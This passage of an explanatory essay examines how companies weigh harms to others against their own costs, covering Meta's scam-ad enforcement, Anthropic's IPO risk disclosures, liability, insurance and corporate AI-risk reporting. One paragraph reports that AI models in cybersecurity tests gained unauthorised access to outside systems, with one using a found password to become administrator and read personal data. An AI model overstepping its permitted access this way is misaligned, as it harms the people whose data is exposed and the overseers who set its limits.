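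Meta used similar logic to choose which scams to fight. In 2022, it classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who posed as celebrities or major brands, because these scams could upset advertisers and public figures and so reduce revenue. A pensioner who loses savings to an unknown "investment adviser" is hurt just as badly, but can't reduce Meta's revenue by withdrawing advertising.

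In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. When a staff member asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies behind many of the ads, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high".

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents "present a selective view". He called the $16 billion estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but gave no corrected figure. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, that Meta had no policy of acting only when forced, and that the team working on China was always meant to be temporary. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134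 million scam ads in 2025.

Meta's own targets support Stone's claim about the limit. The company planned to cut the share of its revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That drop of 2.8 percentage points is nearly 19 times the supposed cap, so 0.15% can't have been the most Meta would give up in total. The fall in user reports is weaker evidence, because users who never get an answer may stop reporting. In 2023, staff found that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

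### Anthropic's warning to investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a prospectus for its initial public offering. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. They total 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

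Anthropic tells investors that people inside and outside the company fear that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the passage, along with an admission that Anthropic's most capable models could meaningfully help people develop chemical or biological weapons. The risk section covers events that "could adversely affect our reputation and brand, business, financial condition", so it presents each harm to other people as something that could also hurt the company.

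| What could happen to other people | How it would reach Anthropic's business |
|---|---|
| Models improve faster than safety measures, and an accident follows | Regulators intervene and the company's reputation suffers |
| Another developer's AI causes a disaster | The public turns against the whole industry and governments impose sweeping rules |
| Data centres use land, water and scarce electricity | Regulators add requirements or charges |

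Some of these harms have already happened on a small scale. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model found a password, used it to become an administrator, changed settings and accessed an individual's personal information.

Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the harms appear only "as they might become a cost to Anthropic". Chakravorti, dean of global business at the Fletcher School of Tufts University, compared the prospectus with his own register of 103 AI risks, which is sorted partly by who was harmed. Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they leave their work to a machine. Chakravorti also cites missing harms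 to people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, and to Kenyan workers who had to read and label toxic content. Neither case involved Anthropic, so they illustrate what a prospectus can leave out, not damage that Anthropic has hidden.

A prospectus is written for investors, and US securities rules tell a company to explain how each risk affects the company or the securities it is selling, so a harm that falls entirely on outsiders doesn't belong in one. The wording of Anthropic's prospectus is therefore poor evidence of what its managers care about. Investors may not want to read about such harms either. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Mark Malek, an investment chief, is "far less worried about AI ending humanity" than about operational or security failures that cost money. His example is the flawed software update that wiped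 out much of the market value of the security company CrowdStrike.

Chakravorti accepts that this is a prospectus's job, but wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for everyone else. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must already balance shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct materially affects, and report on this periodically. But the law only requires the report to go to shareholders, and only they can sue over the duty. Chakravorti adds that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

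In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the filing is too mild even as a warning to investors, since it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The word count doesn't refute this, because much of any prospectus is repetition and standard legal text.

### Dropping a harm and translating it

A company can drop a harm by leaving it out, as Anthropic did with deskilling in its prospectus, or translate it by listing it as a cost to the company, as Anthropic did with existential risk. The two have different effects, though critics of business metrics often describe both as neglect.

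A harm translated into business metrics can still get an owner and a budget. When Meta scored its legal, financial and other risks in 2025, it put scams at the top of the scale, according to Reuters. It had staff, numerical targets and a schedule for its work on scams, which a dropped harm would not have. Stone said that Meta had produced the $16 billion estimate to validate its planned spending against fraud and other abuse.

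However, the company then manages its own cost, which it can reduce by lowering either H or s. Meta did some of both in Japan. Regulators there were searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of ads, to see how well the company was dealing with scams. Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Each deletion removed a real scam, and Stone denies that the practice was misleading. But staff also wrote that the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not go on to impose the advertiser identity checks that Meta had feared.

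Expressing harms in business metrics can also make protecting people look like the risk. Meta tells investors that its efforts against illicit advertising "adversely affect our revenue" and may do so materially in future. This is useful information for shareholders, but a reader who knew only that sentence might think scams were beneficial.

A manager can check whether a business metric captures a harm to third parties by imagining that the harm doubles while courts, regulators and customers react the same way. If the metric would not change, it measures their reaction rather than the harm.

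### Making the company pay

Since Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), economists' standard answer to externalities has been to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. If the voice-cloning company had to cover the pensioners' whole loss, s would be 100%. The $5 million consent checks would then save it $30 million, and it would adopt them without changing its values or the way it calculates costs and benefits. A government can raise s through liability, which lets victims claim compensation, or through taxes and fines.

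After Meta failed to satisfy Taiwan's regulators, they ordered it to verify the identity of every advertiser and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply. Taiwan's digital ministry says that stricter rules over the past year reduced investment scam ads by 96% and impersonation scam ads by 94%. Other measures, such as the government's own AI system for scanning ads, contributed to the decline. In Meta's own tests, verification in Taiwan and Singapore immediately cut scam ads by up to 29%. Taiwan collected only about $590,000 in fines during 2025, so the threat of larger fines had more effect than the fines Meta paid.

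However, Taiwan's verification requirement applied only within its borders. When Meta's system blocked an unverified advertiser there, it showed the ads more often in the other countries that the advertiser had chosen. Staff noted that revenue was "rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that the harm would be too. Meta could have verified advertisers everywhere, but it estimated that this would cost about $2 billion plus up to 4.8% of revenue, and chose to wait until lawmakers required it.

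Fines would have to be large to change that calculation, and they have been growing. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam ads. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels charges Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* that a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. On Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that would be $9.9 billion, almost ten times the most Meta had expected to pay. The Commission also faults Meta for failing to "properly assess the severity and probability of this risk" (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission*). The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks they create for society, so Meta's assessment must cover harm to others as well as to its own business.

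Fines can also come too late to influence the people who make the decisions. MediaPost's *Meta Fined $25B Over Privacy, Content Moderation* (2026) reports that a New Mexico judge fined Meta $25 billion in October 2026. The jury had found more than 43 million violations of consumer protection law in a case centred on a data breach from a personality quiz, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for over 43 million violations* (2026). The case did not concern scam ads, but it suggests that a company can badly underestimate fines. The scandal over the quiz data had broken in 2018, eight years before the fine. To a company that discounts future costs at 10% a year, a dollar due in eight years is worth 47 cents.

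An advantage of liability over a capped fine is that the amount owed grows with the harm. Meta estimated that rules making it liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it as much as $9.3 billion. The law can also divide one loss very unevenly among companies. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims tricked into sending money, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. A platform that carried the scam ad owes nothing under this rule. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 that a platform should compensate banks if it had been told about fraudulent content and didn't remove it.

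Lawsuits work best when a victim can identify the loss and the company responsible. In September 2026, a German court held Meta liable for other people's fake ads and ordered it to pay damages, according to The News International's *Meta hit by German court ruling over fake ads* (2026). The plaintiffs were a financial website and its founder, whose name and picture fraudsters had used. They could see the ads, collect them and report them. A pensioner deceived by a phone call in a clone of a grandson's voice has only a memory of the call, and would have to find out which of a dozen products made the voice.

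Higher damages can make up for victims who never sue. Polinsky and Shavell showed in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that if courts hold a company responsible for only one loss in ten, each award must be ten times the loss for the company to pay the full cost. US courts seldom allow much more than that, so the method fails when the company is held responsible for only one loss in a hundred, because each award would have to be a hundred times the loss.

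Liability also fails when nobody can prove causation. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. Suppose a companion chatbot raises the rate of severe depression among its heavy users from 100 to 120 cases per 100,000 a year. It caused 20 of the 120 cases, so there is a 17% chance that it caused any particular one. On statistics alone, every victim would lose and the company would pay nothing. If the rate had risen to 250 instead, the chance would be 60%. Every victim could then win, and the company would pay for 250 cases after causing 150. Individual evidence, such as a user's conversation records, may change the result in a particular case, but a small increase in a common illness will mostly go uncompensated.

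A fine or tax does not require proof that a particular person was harmed. Taiwan can fine Meta for an unverified scam ad even if nobody lost money on it, and a government could charge a chatbot's developer for each heavy user. Setting the right amount is difficult. If the charge is too low, it won't change what the company does. If it is too high, it may drive out a product that does more good than harm, because the company does not collect all the benefits of its product. To set the charge well, the government needs to know the average harm per user. Often only the company can measure that, and it has a reason not to if it expects to pay for any harm it finds.

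## Catastrophic harms: losses larger than the company

If victims always sued, courts always identified the company responsible and each award covered the whole loss, the internalised share s would be 100% for the voice-cloning fraud, because the company could pay the $50 million. For a catastrophic harm, s would still be low, because the loss would far exceed what the company could pay.

### A company cannot lose more than it owns

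Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed how this changes behaviour before any accident happens. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, since either takes everything. Limited liability similarly caps shareholders' losses at the value of their shares.

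Suppose an AI developer worth $5 billion sells a model with a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, perhaps by helping someone release a virus. Assume that everyone knows this probability. The expected harm to society is

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year

The owners can lose at most $5 billion, so their own expected loss is no more than

0.001 × $5 billion = $5 million a year

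In the company's register, the virus therefore ranks the same as five $1 million outages a year. The share s is 5%, and it shrinks as the harm grows. If the virus did $1 trillion of damage instead, the company's figure would still be $5 million. Courts could not correct this with punitive damages, because the company already can't pay the basic award.

Even $5 billion overstates what victims would receive. Much of a young company's value comes from profit that investors expect it to earn later, and that value would vanish after a disaster.

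Shavell's model also shows how much a company would spend on safety. Society does best when it minimises the sum of safety spending, x, and expected harm:

x + p(x) × L

Here L is the loss and p(x) is its probability, which falls as spending rises. Suppose $10 million a year halves the probability of the virus, $20 million cuts it to a third and $30 million to a quarter. The sum is lowest when the company spends about $22 million. But the company replaces L with its own value of $5 billion, so the first dollar of safety spending reduces its expected loss by only 50 cents, and it spends nothing. Any company worth less than $10 billion would do the same, and one worth $20 billion would spend about $4 million.

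This assumes strict liability, under which the company pays however careful it was. A negligence rule gives a stronger incentive to take care, because a company that took proper care owes nothing. If courts defined proper care as spending $22 million a year, a company worth just over $25 billion would spend the full amount, even though it could pay only about a quarter of the damage, but the $5 billion company would still rather risk the lawsuit.

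Insurance could put the missing $95 million back into the accounts. A fair premium for full cover would be $100 million a year, which the company might be able to afford, though it could never afford the disaster. But 95% of that premium would pay for losses the company could otherwise leave to the victims, so it has little reason to buy insurance. A government can make insurance compulsory, as most US states do for drivers. Shavell found that this leads to proper care if insurers can see how careful each customer is and charge accordingly. If they can't, compulsory insurance may make companies less careful, because an insured company no longer has even its own assets at stake.

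A government could instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that this may undesirably keep some companies out of an activity. For example, a start-up that could pay $100 million a year for the risk it creates would have to close because it does not own $100 billion.

The most a company can lose depends on how much it is worth. A company worth $3 trillion could pay for all the damage from the virus, unless it had put the model in a small subsidiary and courts refused to hold the parent company liable.

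### How a grid ranks a disaster below a nuisance

Many companies would never arrive at the $5 million figure, because they score risks on a grid. Suppose the developer uses a five-by-five grid whose top impact band is "over $10 million", and compares the virus with two ordinary risks. A server-room fire would cost $12 million and has a 0.1% annual chance of happening. A faulty update to the help pages would cost $50,000 and has a 40% annual chance.

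| Risk | Likelihood × impact | Score | Expected yearly loss to the company | Expected yearly loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered virus | 1 × 5 | 5 | $5 million | $100 million |
| Server-room fire | 1 × 5 | 5 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Faulty update | 3 × 2 | 6 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The grid ranks the faulty update above the virus, although the expected loss from the virus is 250 times larger for the company and 5,000 times larger for society. Limited liability can't explain this mistake, because the company is misjudging its own interests as well as everyone else's.

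The risk analyst Anthony Cox set out the mathematics of such errors in 2008. One is range compression, in which a grid gives the same rating to risks of very different sizes, such as the virus and the fire. The UK's National Risk Register also does this, scoring both a disaster that kills 2,000 people and one that kills two million as 5 for deaths. Cox also found that a typical grid can reliably rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, sometimes fewer than 10%.

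Risk grids do worst when the likelier risks are also the milder ones. In that case, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains, Cox showed that a manager may do better by ranking risks at random. Suppose a two-by-two grid scores likelihood and impact from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.5 as high, and each risk's two scores add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and an impact of 0.35 is low on both, and its expected loss is 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.7 and an impact of 0.05 is high on one, so the grid ranks it higher, but its expected loss is only 0.035. The grid ranks every pair of risks from those two cells in the wrong order, whereas tossing a coin would get about half of them right. Real risks rarely fit this pattern exactly, but companies do tend to have many small failures and few disasters.

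Adding more bands at the top can still leave the virus below the invented retailer's wrong refund advice, which scored 9 with an expected loss of $40,000. If the developer gives 6 to losses up to $1 billion, 7 up to $10 billion and 8 up to $100 billion, the virus scores 8. The error comes from multiplying the scores. Each band covers losses several times larger than the one below, so the scores behave roughly like logarithms, and the developer should add them instead. With addition, the virus gets 9 and the refund advice 6.

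Grids remain popular because they are easy to read and need little data. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) says that people recommend them most when data are scarce, as they usually are for catastrophes. A review in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, examined 30 industry papers that promoted grids as best practice, and listed range compression as one of their known flaws. A company can limit the damage by sending every risk in the top impact band to the board, whatever its likelihood, but the board still needs another way to distinguish the virus from the fire.

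### Leaving out the worst one per cent

Banks have used more exact measures than a grid, but one of the most popular, value at risk (VaR), left out the largest losses by design. VaR is the loss that a company should not exceed in a chosen share of periods, often 99%. It gave directors a single figure, in money, for a whole trading floor. J.P. Morgan published its method in 1994, and regulators soon let banks use VaR to calculate how much capital they needed.

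VaR does not measure how large losses can get in the remaining 1% of years. Suppose that, apart from the virus, the AI developer loses $20 million in 5% of years and nothing in the others. Its 99% VaR is $20 million. Adding the 0.1% chance of losing all $5 billion to the virus does not change the VaR, because that loss falls entirely within the worst 1% of years.

The Swiss bank UBS lost about $18.7 billion on American mortgage investments in 2007, many of them the supposedly safest slices of bundled mortgages. According to the bank's 2008 report to shareholders, traders had bought protection against the first few per cent of losses on some of these slices, and UBS treated those holdings as fully hedged. The holdings did not count towards the traders' value-at-risk (VaR) limits, so the traders could go on buying. The VaR estimates relied on past prices, and American house prices had not fallen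 nationwide in the recent past.

Expected shortfall is a repair for the gap in VaR. It is the average loss in the worst 1% of years, so a larger disaster always raises it. For the AI developer, the virus makes up a tenth of those years and the $20 million losses make up the rest:

0.1 × $5 billion + 0.9 × $20 million = $518 million

In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall in its rules on trading risk. Expected shortfall is harder to check. A bank can check a daily 99% VaR by counting the days on which it loses more, which should be two or three a year, but it needs many more bad days to check its average loss on the worst days. Expected shortfall also depends heavily on a probability that the company can only guess. If the chance of the virus is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the expected shortfall drops to about $70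 million.

A better formula also doesn't change whose losses are counted. The developer's expected shortfall would be about $10 billion if it included the harm to everyone, but a bank or an AI company normally has no reason to calculate it that way.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance would put a price on the risk that managers could use even if they didn't care about anyone else's losses. If the law required the developer to buy $100 billion of cover, and an insurer sold it for $150 million a year, the budget would include the risk of the virus as an ordinary cost. But in 2025 and 2026, many insurers moved away from covering AI risks.

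In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, published clauses that exclude generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from the technology (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). A year later, an insurance marketplace counted 4,078 records of such exclusions in state filings, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). State regulators approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI, according to the think tank CSIS (2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*).

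These numbers are for filings, not policies, and an insurer may never use a clause it has filed. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use what it filed. In September 2026, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

The exclusions are also weak evidence about catastrophes, because they deal mostly with everyday claims. Under the broadest clause, a builder who used AI for a single cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that job. Insurers are unsure what even ordinary AI failures will cost. CSIS lists losses ranging from C$812, for wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, which Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

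Cover for the developers themselves is better evidence. Insurance Journal (2025) summarised a press report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source put the amount much lower. Even $300 million is only 0.3% of the $100 billion of harm from the invented virus. If the chance of that harm is 0.1% a year, the fair price of the cover is $300,000 a year, whether the virus does $300 million of damage or $100 billion. An insurer with a low limit, like a company with few assets, therefore has no reason to estimate how much larger the losses could be.

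OpenAI has also considered a captive, which is an insurance company that a business sets up to cover itself. A captive can set money aside for a bad year, but the money at stake is still OpenAI's own unless the captive passes some of the risk to outside insurers.

Insurers worry most about many customers failing together. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could bear a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their failures are unrelated, the insurer pays about $100 million every year and almost never more than $140 million. If they all rely on the same AI model and it fails for everyone, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10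 billion in the other. The average yearly loss is the same, but the insurer now needs $10 billion on hand to avoid being judgment-proof too.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for any one insurer to cover, and perhaps for all insurers together (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have legal reasons to overstate risks there, but this warning agrees with what brokers say.

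Insurers have started to sell AI policies. The reinsurer Munich Re agrees an error rate with the customer and pays out if the system exceeds that rate, which works because errors are frequent enough to measure. The specialist firms Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offer up to $25 million and $50 million per customer, respectively. Insurers can therefore price certain AI failures, but none of these policies comes close to covering catastrophic losses.

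Governments have stepped in for other risks of this kind. The United States has limited and backed the liability of nuclear plants since 1957, and it has shared insurers' terrorism losses since 2002. In both cases, private insurers price losses up to a certain level, and public money or a legal cap deals with losses above it. CSIS wants a similar scheme for AI but notes that one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses, whereas a reactor accident happens at one known site.

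In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) is more hopeful that insurance could make AI safer. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues for compulsory insurance against catastrophes only, preferably from one insurer that the main developers own jointly. Trout reasons that customers already punish a company for a faulty product, but markets do much less about accidents that hurt outsiders. A single insurer would also gain from safety research that helps every developer. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of an insurer that covers a whole street and benefits when any house becomes fire-resistant.

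The history of cyber insurance suggests that insurers may be late to price AI catastrophes, and that their pricing may still do little to prevent them. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS cites research by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the policy scholar Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover rather than on making customers secure.

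### Wouldn't a company fear its own ruin?

An executive might object that this arithmetic is irrelevant. A disaster on this scale would destroy the company, which is the worst thing that can happen to it, so its managers already have every reason to prevent one.

Managers might well pay more than $5 million a year to remove a 0.1% chance of ruin, because they would lose their jobs and reputations and can't spread that risk as an investor with shares in 500 companies can. But fear of ruin gives them no reason to care how much damage the company does as it fails. If a safeguard would cut the harm from $100 billion to $10 billion, the company fails either way and gains nothing by paying for it.

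Suppose the developer also has a 5% chance each year of losing to competitors and closing. Delaying its next model for three months of tests would cut the chance of the virus from 0.1% to 0.05% but raise the chance of losing to competitors to 5.1%. Its total chance of failure would rise from 5.1% to 5.15%. A company that cared only about survival would skip the tests, although they are worth $50 million a year to everyone else. Trout thinks this pressure is real and describes AI developers as being in an "existential race to capture market share".

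Trout names two further reasons why fear of ruin may be too weak. An accident at one developer would damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power's, and the developer that caused it would bear only part of that harm. And managers who expect a government rescue may not expect their company to be ruined.

### Founders who do not need a figure

Founders and directors may also care about a catastrophe for reasons that no metric records, including that they could die in it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, and someone who believes that has little need for a dollar value to take the risk seriously. In a letter to investors quoted by Ortutay, Anthropic's founders call the company "deeply values-driven" and say they started it largely to help the world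 gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

A company writes such a letter partly to attract buyers, so its actions are better evidence. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Anthropic now warns investors that the dispute could drive other customers away. A company that followed only its revenue forecast would probably have given in. But the dispute was about how a customer could use the models, so it does not show how much Anthropic would give up to make a disaster less likely.

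EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors it may delay, restrict or withhold a model that needs more safety tests, even if this hurts its competitive position. The statement leaves the company free to put safety first but does not commit it to doing so. Some of its staff have not found such assurances enough. In September 2026 a researcher quit, warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

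A founder who sincerely wants to prevent a catastrophe may still wrongly believe that the company's own model is safe. Trout expects overconfidence in a young industry full of venture-backed start-ups.

A founder with enough control can still set aside $22 million a year for safety without any calculation. But in a company with thousands of employees, the founder does not decide which tests an engineer runs. The manager who does may have a revenue target and a list of outages to fix, but no figure for the risk from the virus.

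## Which AI risks the largest companies acknowledge

Outsiders cannot read a company's risk register to see whether its managers have a figure for the risk of an engineered virus, but they can read what the company publishes. If companies attend mainly to risks that affect their own business figures, those risks should appear often in their public documents, and harms to everyone else should appear rarely.

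In an October 2026 study, Saeri and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined such documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. The sample included the 100 largest by market value and 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. Their findings fit the prediction fairly well, but also fit several other explanations.

### What 200 companies say

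The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, along with sustainability reports, AI principles and corporate policies. They searched these for 165 terms, such as "deepfake" and "algorithmic bias", and found about 7,000 passages. A language model then marked which of 24 AI risks, if any, the company acknowledged in each passage, and a person reviewed the evidence before counting a risk as acknowledged. A company only had to recognise that a risk existed or mattered, and did not have to say what it was doing about it.

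Deciding whether a passage acknowledges any risk is partly a matter of judgement. Agreement between pairs of human coders was between 0.43 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between the model and the human coders was between 0.64 and 0.88, so the model was no less reliable than they were.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none (95% interval 54% to 70%). In that estimate, each of the 100 companies chosen at random from the other 900 represents nine companies, which implies that about 65 of the 100 acknowledged none (32 + 9 × 65 = 617).

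Discrimination was the most widely acknowledged AI risk, cited by 41% of the top 100 companies, followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35%), fraud and scams (29%), loss of privacy (26%) and the devaluation of human creativity (25%). These five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements. None of the 100 companies acknowledged power centralisation, in which AI concentrates power in whoever controls it, or what the researchers call competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race to deploy AI at the expense of safety.

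### What the experts feared most

To judge whether companies were discussing the right risks, the researchers compared the risks companies discussed with a ranking from their own late-2025 survey of 272 AI experts on the same 24 risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey, a Delphi study in which experts see each other's anonymous answers after each round and can then revise their own.

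For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. They were asked to look five years ahead and assume no new safeguards. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching it. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity.

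| Risk | Experts' average probability of a catastrophe by late 2030 | Share of the top 100 companies that acknowledge it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 35% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 0% |
| False information | 12.8% | 16% |

Across the 23 risks compared, which exclude the welfare of AI systems, severity and acknowledgement were uncorrelated. The rank correlation was −0.16, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. With so few risks, the 95% interval is wide, from −0.54 to 0.28. Companies may say somewhat less about the worst risks, or slightly more, but a close match between severity and acknowledgement is unlikely.

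Experts rated weapons and cyberattacks as severe risks, and 35% of companies mentioned them, probably because they fear attacks on their own systems. The category covers everything from AI-written malware to biological weapons, so a bank that warns of more capable hackers counts as acknowledging it, even if the bank has never considered an engineered virus.

The experts could also be wrong. They specialise in AI risk, some volunteered for the panel, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Exaggerating every risk by the same factor would not change the ranking or the correlation. But the ranking is fragile, since the five risks in the table all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth when every expert named three top concerns.

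Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk when their own sector was more vulnerable to it. The panel rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5. In the top 100, each additional point on this scale was associated with a rise of 7.4 percentage points in the share of companies that acknowledged the risk, or about 15 percentage points between "moderately" and "extremely" vulnerable. Even where the panel rated a sector extremely vulnerable to a risk, companies in that sector did not acknowledge it in 77% of cases.

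The experts also rated who should deal with each risk, but Saeri and colleagues found no apparent link between those ratings and which risks companies acknowledged. The experts held developers of general-purpose AI responsible for almost every risk on the list. Of the 13 such developers in the top 100, 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. One company more or fewer would change either figure by nearly eight points, much less than the gap between them.

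### What companies tell American investors

Companies listed in the United States must describe their most significant risks in an annual filing called a 10-K. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings and found that the share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024.

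The researchers then read the AI passages in 50 companies' filings for 2024 and sorted them by hand. Ten were the largest American technology firms, and the other 40 were drawn at random. Legal risks, such as new rules, lawsuits and copyright claims, took up the most space, followed by competitive risks.

"Competitive" means something different in the filings than in the MIT study. In the filings, companies tell investors that rivals might adopt AI faster or that keeping up might require huge investments. In the MIT study, the term refers to the danger that a race between developers leads them to release unsafe systems. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that this race might hurt people.

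Many of the 50 companies mentioned harms to society, most often cyberattacks and fraud. But the large technology firms tended to blame outsiders for these harms and seldom discussed their own part in them. Meta, for example, warned that it "may not have insight into, or control over" what third parties do with AI.

None of the 50 filings mentioned environmental damage from AI, lost jobs or dangerous capabilities, but 16% of the top 100 companies in the MIT study acknowledged environmental harm. The samples and the types of document both differ. A 10-K covers risks to the company and its securities, whereas a sustainability report is also written for readers who care about emissions. Some companies may therefore recognise a harm but leave it out of the 10-K that investors read. Similarly, Anthropic's prospectus presented harms to others as threats to the company's own business.

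### Risks that come back as a bill

Saeri and colleagues think their results are consistent with earlier research in which companies report the risks to their own finances and neglect those whose harms fall on the public. The five risks that companies acknowledged most often can all cost them money in familiar ways. Rejected job applicants sue, hackers shut down systems, fraudsters take money, and regulators fine companies that leak personal data. The category for human creativity includes AI that reproduces existing work, for which authors have sued, whereas it is much harder to sue a company for joining an AI race.

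Discrimination and unequal performance fit this account particularly well. Of the top 100 companies, 41% acknowledged discrimination, but only 4% acknowledged unequal performance, in which a system works less well for some groups, such as a skin-cancer detector that misses more tumours on dark skin. Both harm particular groups of people, but only discrimination has a well-known body of law against it. The two categories are hard to separate, though, so some of the gap may come from how the researchers sorted the passages.

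Other results fit less well. Sixteen of the top 100 companies acknowledged environmental harm, much of which affects people outside the companies. Only six acknowledged overreliance on AI, although families have sued chatbot developers over suicides. The number may be low because few of the companies run a chatbot that people confide in, but a similar explanation could be found for almost any result.

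The argument's main weakness is that it sorts the risks by cost after the results are known, and nobody in the study estimated what each risk would cost a company. A fairer test would be to have insurers or trial lawyers rank the 24 risks by likely cost to a typical company before seeing which ones companies acknowledge.

The Delphi panel's ratings offer some indirect support. The panel rated AI users, and members of the public affected by AI, as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. It usually rated developers as only moderately or highly vulnerable, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to developers' exposure to lawsuits, bad publicity and regulation rather than the direct harms that users suffer. The experts thought that only part of the harm falls on the developer, but they did not say for which risks that part is largest.

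### Harms that already have a measure

A company also needs a way to measure a risk before it can put a figure on it, and researchers have developed far more measures for some harms than for others. Rismani and colleagues reviewed 791 measures of AI ethics and found that about 90% dealt with fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, with fairness alone accounting for 46%. The other seven principles, including dignity, responsibility and avoiding harm, accounted for the remaining 10% or so.

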